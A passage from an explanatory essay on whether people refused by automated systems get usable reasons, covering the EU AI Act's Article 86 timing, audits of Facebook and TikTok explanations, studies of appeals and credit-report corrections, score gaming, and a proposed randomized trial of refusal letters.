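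It is unclear whether April can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, postponed three of its sections for these systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in none of those sections, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system. An employer could argue that until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk and nobody has the right. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives December 2027 as the date for high-risk obligations but doesn't mention this problem.

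Under the amended text, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old ranking system and argue that it owes April no explanation.

### What platforms tell their users

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria by which they recommend content, why some count more than others, and how users can change them. This statement describes the system in general, so users can't learn from it why a particular video appeared. Platforms must also give reasons when they remove a post or restrict an account.

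Facebook explained individual advertisements before this law existed, through a link labelled "Why am I seeing this?" In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues published an audit of these explanations. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected the advertisements and explanations they saw. The researchers then bought advertisements aimed at the volunteers, so they could compare the characteristics they had selected with those Facebook disclosed.

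The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from age, sex and location, they named at most one characteristic, however many the advertiser had chosen. If several were of the same kind, Facebook tended to show the most common one. An advertiser targeting people interested in a particular illness could therefore add a characteristic that nearly everyone shared, such as using a mobile phone, and the explanation might mention only that. Some explanations also mentioned characteristics the advertiser had never selected.

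The lending rules forbid this kind of omission if the missing factor was a principal reason for a refusal. Facebook has since expanded its explanations, so the audit may not describe the current version. The audit's method is still useful, because auditors who place the advertisements themselves don't need access to Facebook's code.

Later audits found similar faults elsewhere. Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to examine TikTok's explanations for recommended videos, so they had a complete record of what each account had done. Many explanations were generic, and some cited things the accounts had not done, such as commenting on similar videos. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analysed 353 million moderation records that eight large social media platforms had submitted to a public EU database over 100 days. Many of the records were inconsistent, and X's had the most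 problems. The database doesn't show whether the affected users understood the reasons or could act on them.

### Theories people make for themselves

People who get no explanation often invent one. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know an algorithm selected the posts in their feed. Some had assumed that friends whose posts they never saw were hiding those posts from them. The researchers then showed participants their feed next to a list of everything their friends had posted.

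In a second paper, Eslami and colleagues described ten "folk theories" these users held about how the feed worked. One was that Facebook showed more from friends they interacted with, and another was that it favoured posts popular with everyone. People planned their behaviour around these theories, for example by liking a friend's posts to see more of them. Those who had just learned about the algorithm formed theories quickly once they could compare the two feeds.

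A rough theory of how a system works can be enough to act on if it is right about what a person wants to change. Two to six months after the first study, participants reported using Facebook more actively and feeling more in control. The researchers did not test whether participants' actions changed their feeds as intended, and people can feel in control of a setting that does nothing. Someone who likes a friend's post can watch how their feed changes over the next few days. April gets no such feedback, because each application takes weeks and she never sees how a different one would have ranked.

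### Do reasons change what happens next?

There is little direct evidence on whether people who receive better reasons get better outcomes. The best evidence on correcting errors comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which had about 1,000 people check their credit reports for a study published in 2012. A quarter found a mistake that might affect their scores, and a fifth got at least one report changed after disputing it. About one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. An expert helped the participants read their reports, so the study shows what corrections can achieve but not how many people would make them without help.

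Few people seem to use their right to appeal, judging by the figures that exist. The health policy organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of private Medicare insurers' refusals in 2023 to approve treatment in advance. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. This suggests that many people with good cases never appealed, even though insurers have to state their reasons. Most of the other refusals weren't necessarily wrong, though, because the people who appealed probably had stronger cases. The figures include refusals made by staff as well as by software.

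Explaining a decision seems to help some people get a better result next time. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) studied 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that people who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from software worked about as well as those from human moderators. But the moderators chose when to explain, and communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways from those that don't.

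Tatiana Homonoff and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, telling a randomly chosen group that they could look up their credit scores. Borrowers in that group made fewer late payments, and their scores rose slightly. But the experiment can't show how much a list of reasons would have added, because these borrowers were learning their scores and had not just been refused a loan.

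### Would explanations help people cheat?

Rudin answers the worry about gaming by arguing that a good scoring system rewards only real improvement. This is true of factors that affect someone's ability to repay, such as debt, but not of signs of reliability that people can copy. For example, some Americans have paid strangers to add them as authorised users of old credit card accounts, which raised their scores without making them any more likely to repay a loan.

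Daniel Björkegren and colleagues tested this in a field experiment in Kenya with a smartphone app that imitated digital lenders, which score people partly on how they use their phones. Participants could earn money by changing their behaviour to suit the scoring rule. When the researchers revealed the rule, a version that accounted for how easily people could fake each behaviour did better than an ordinary one. A lender that plans to reveal its rule can therefore give less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, but it may lose some accuracy if nobody was going to cheat.

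A reason for one refusal also reveals much less than a whole formula. Knowing that he was refused because of "debt" wouldn't help Tom cheat, and the only sure way for him to use that reason is to owe less. The risk is greater in fraud detection, where a cheat can learn exactly what to change from a single specific reason. Organised groups could also collect thousands of refusal letters and work out the rule from them.

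People can also abuse the process for correcting errors. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. If many of these complaints are baseless, honest ones may take longer to resolve. That is a reason to check complaints more efficiently, but withholding explanations would also hurt people who have found a real mistake.

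### An experiment with refusal letters

Complaint totals can't measure whether explanations work, because they leave out people who received a poor explanation and gave up. The public data will also become less detailed. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the agency will stop publishing people's own accounts of their complaints.

A large lender could test whether people can use explanations to contest or change a decision by randomly varying its refusal letters. Everyone would get the reasons the law requires. A second group would also learn how much each factor would have had to change for approval, and a third would also see the data the lender had used and get a simple way to dispute it. The lender would then record for a year who disputed an entry, who won, who applied again and who got a loan. If 20% of people with the standard letter got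 a loan within the year, the study would need about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%.

The lender would also need to follow the new loans until it was clear who repaid. If people who had received the detailed letters repaid as often as other borrowers with the same scores, their improvement was probably real. If they defaulted more often, some had probably learned to raise their scores without becoming better able to repay.
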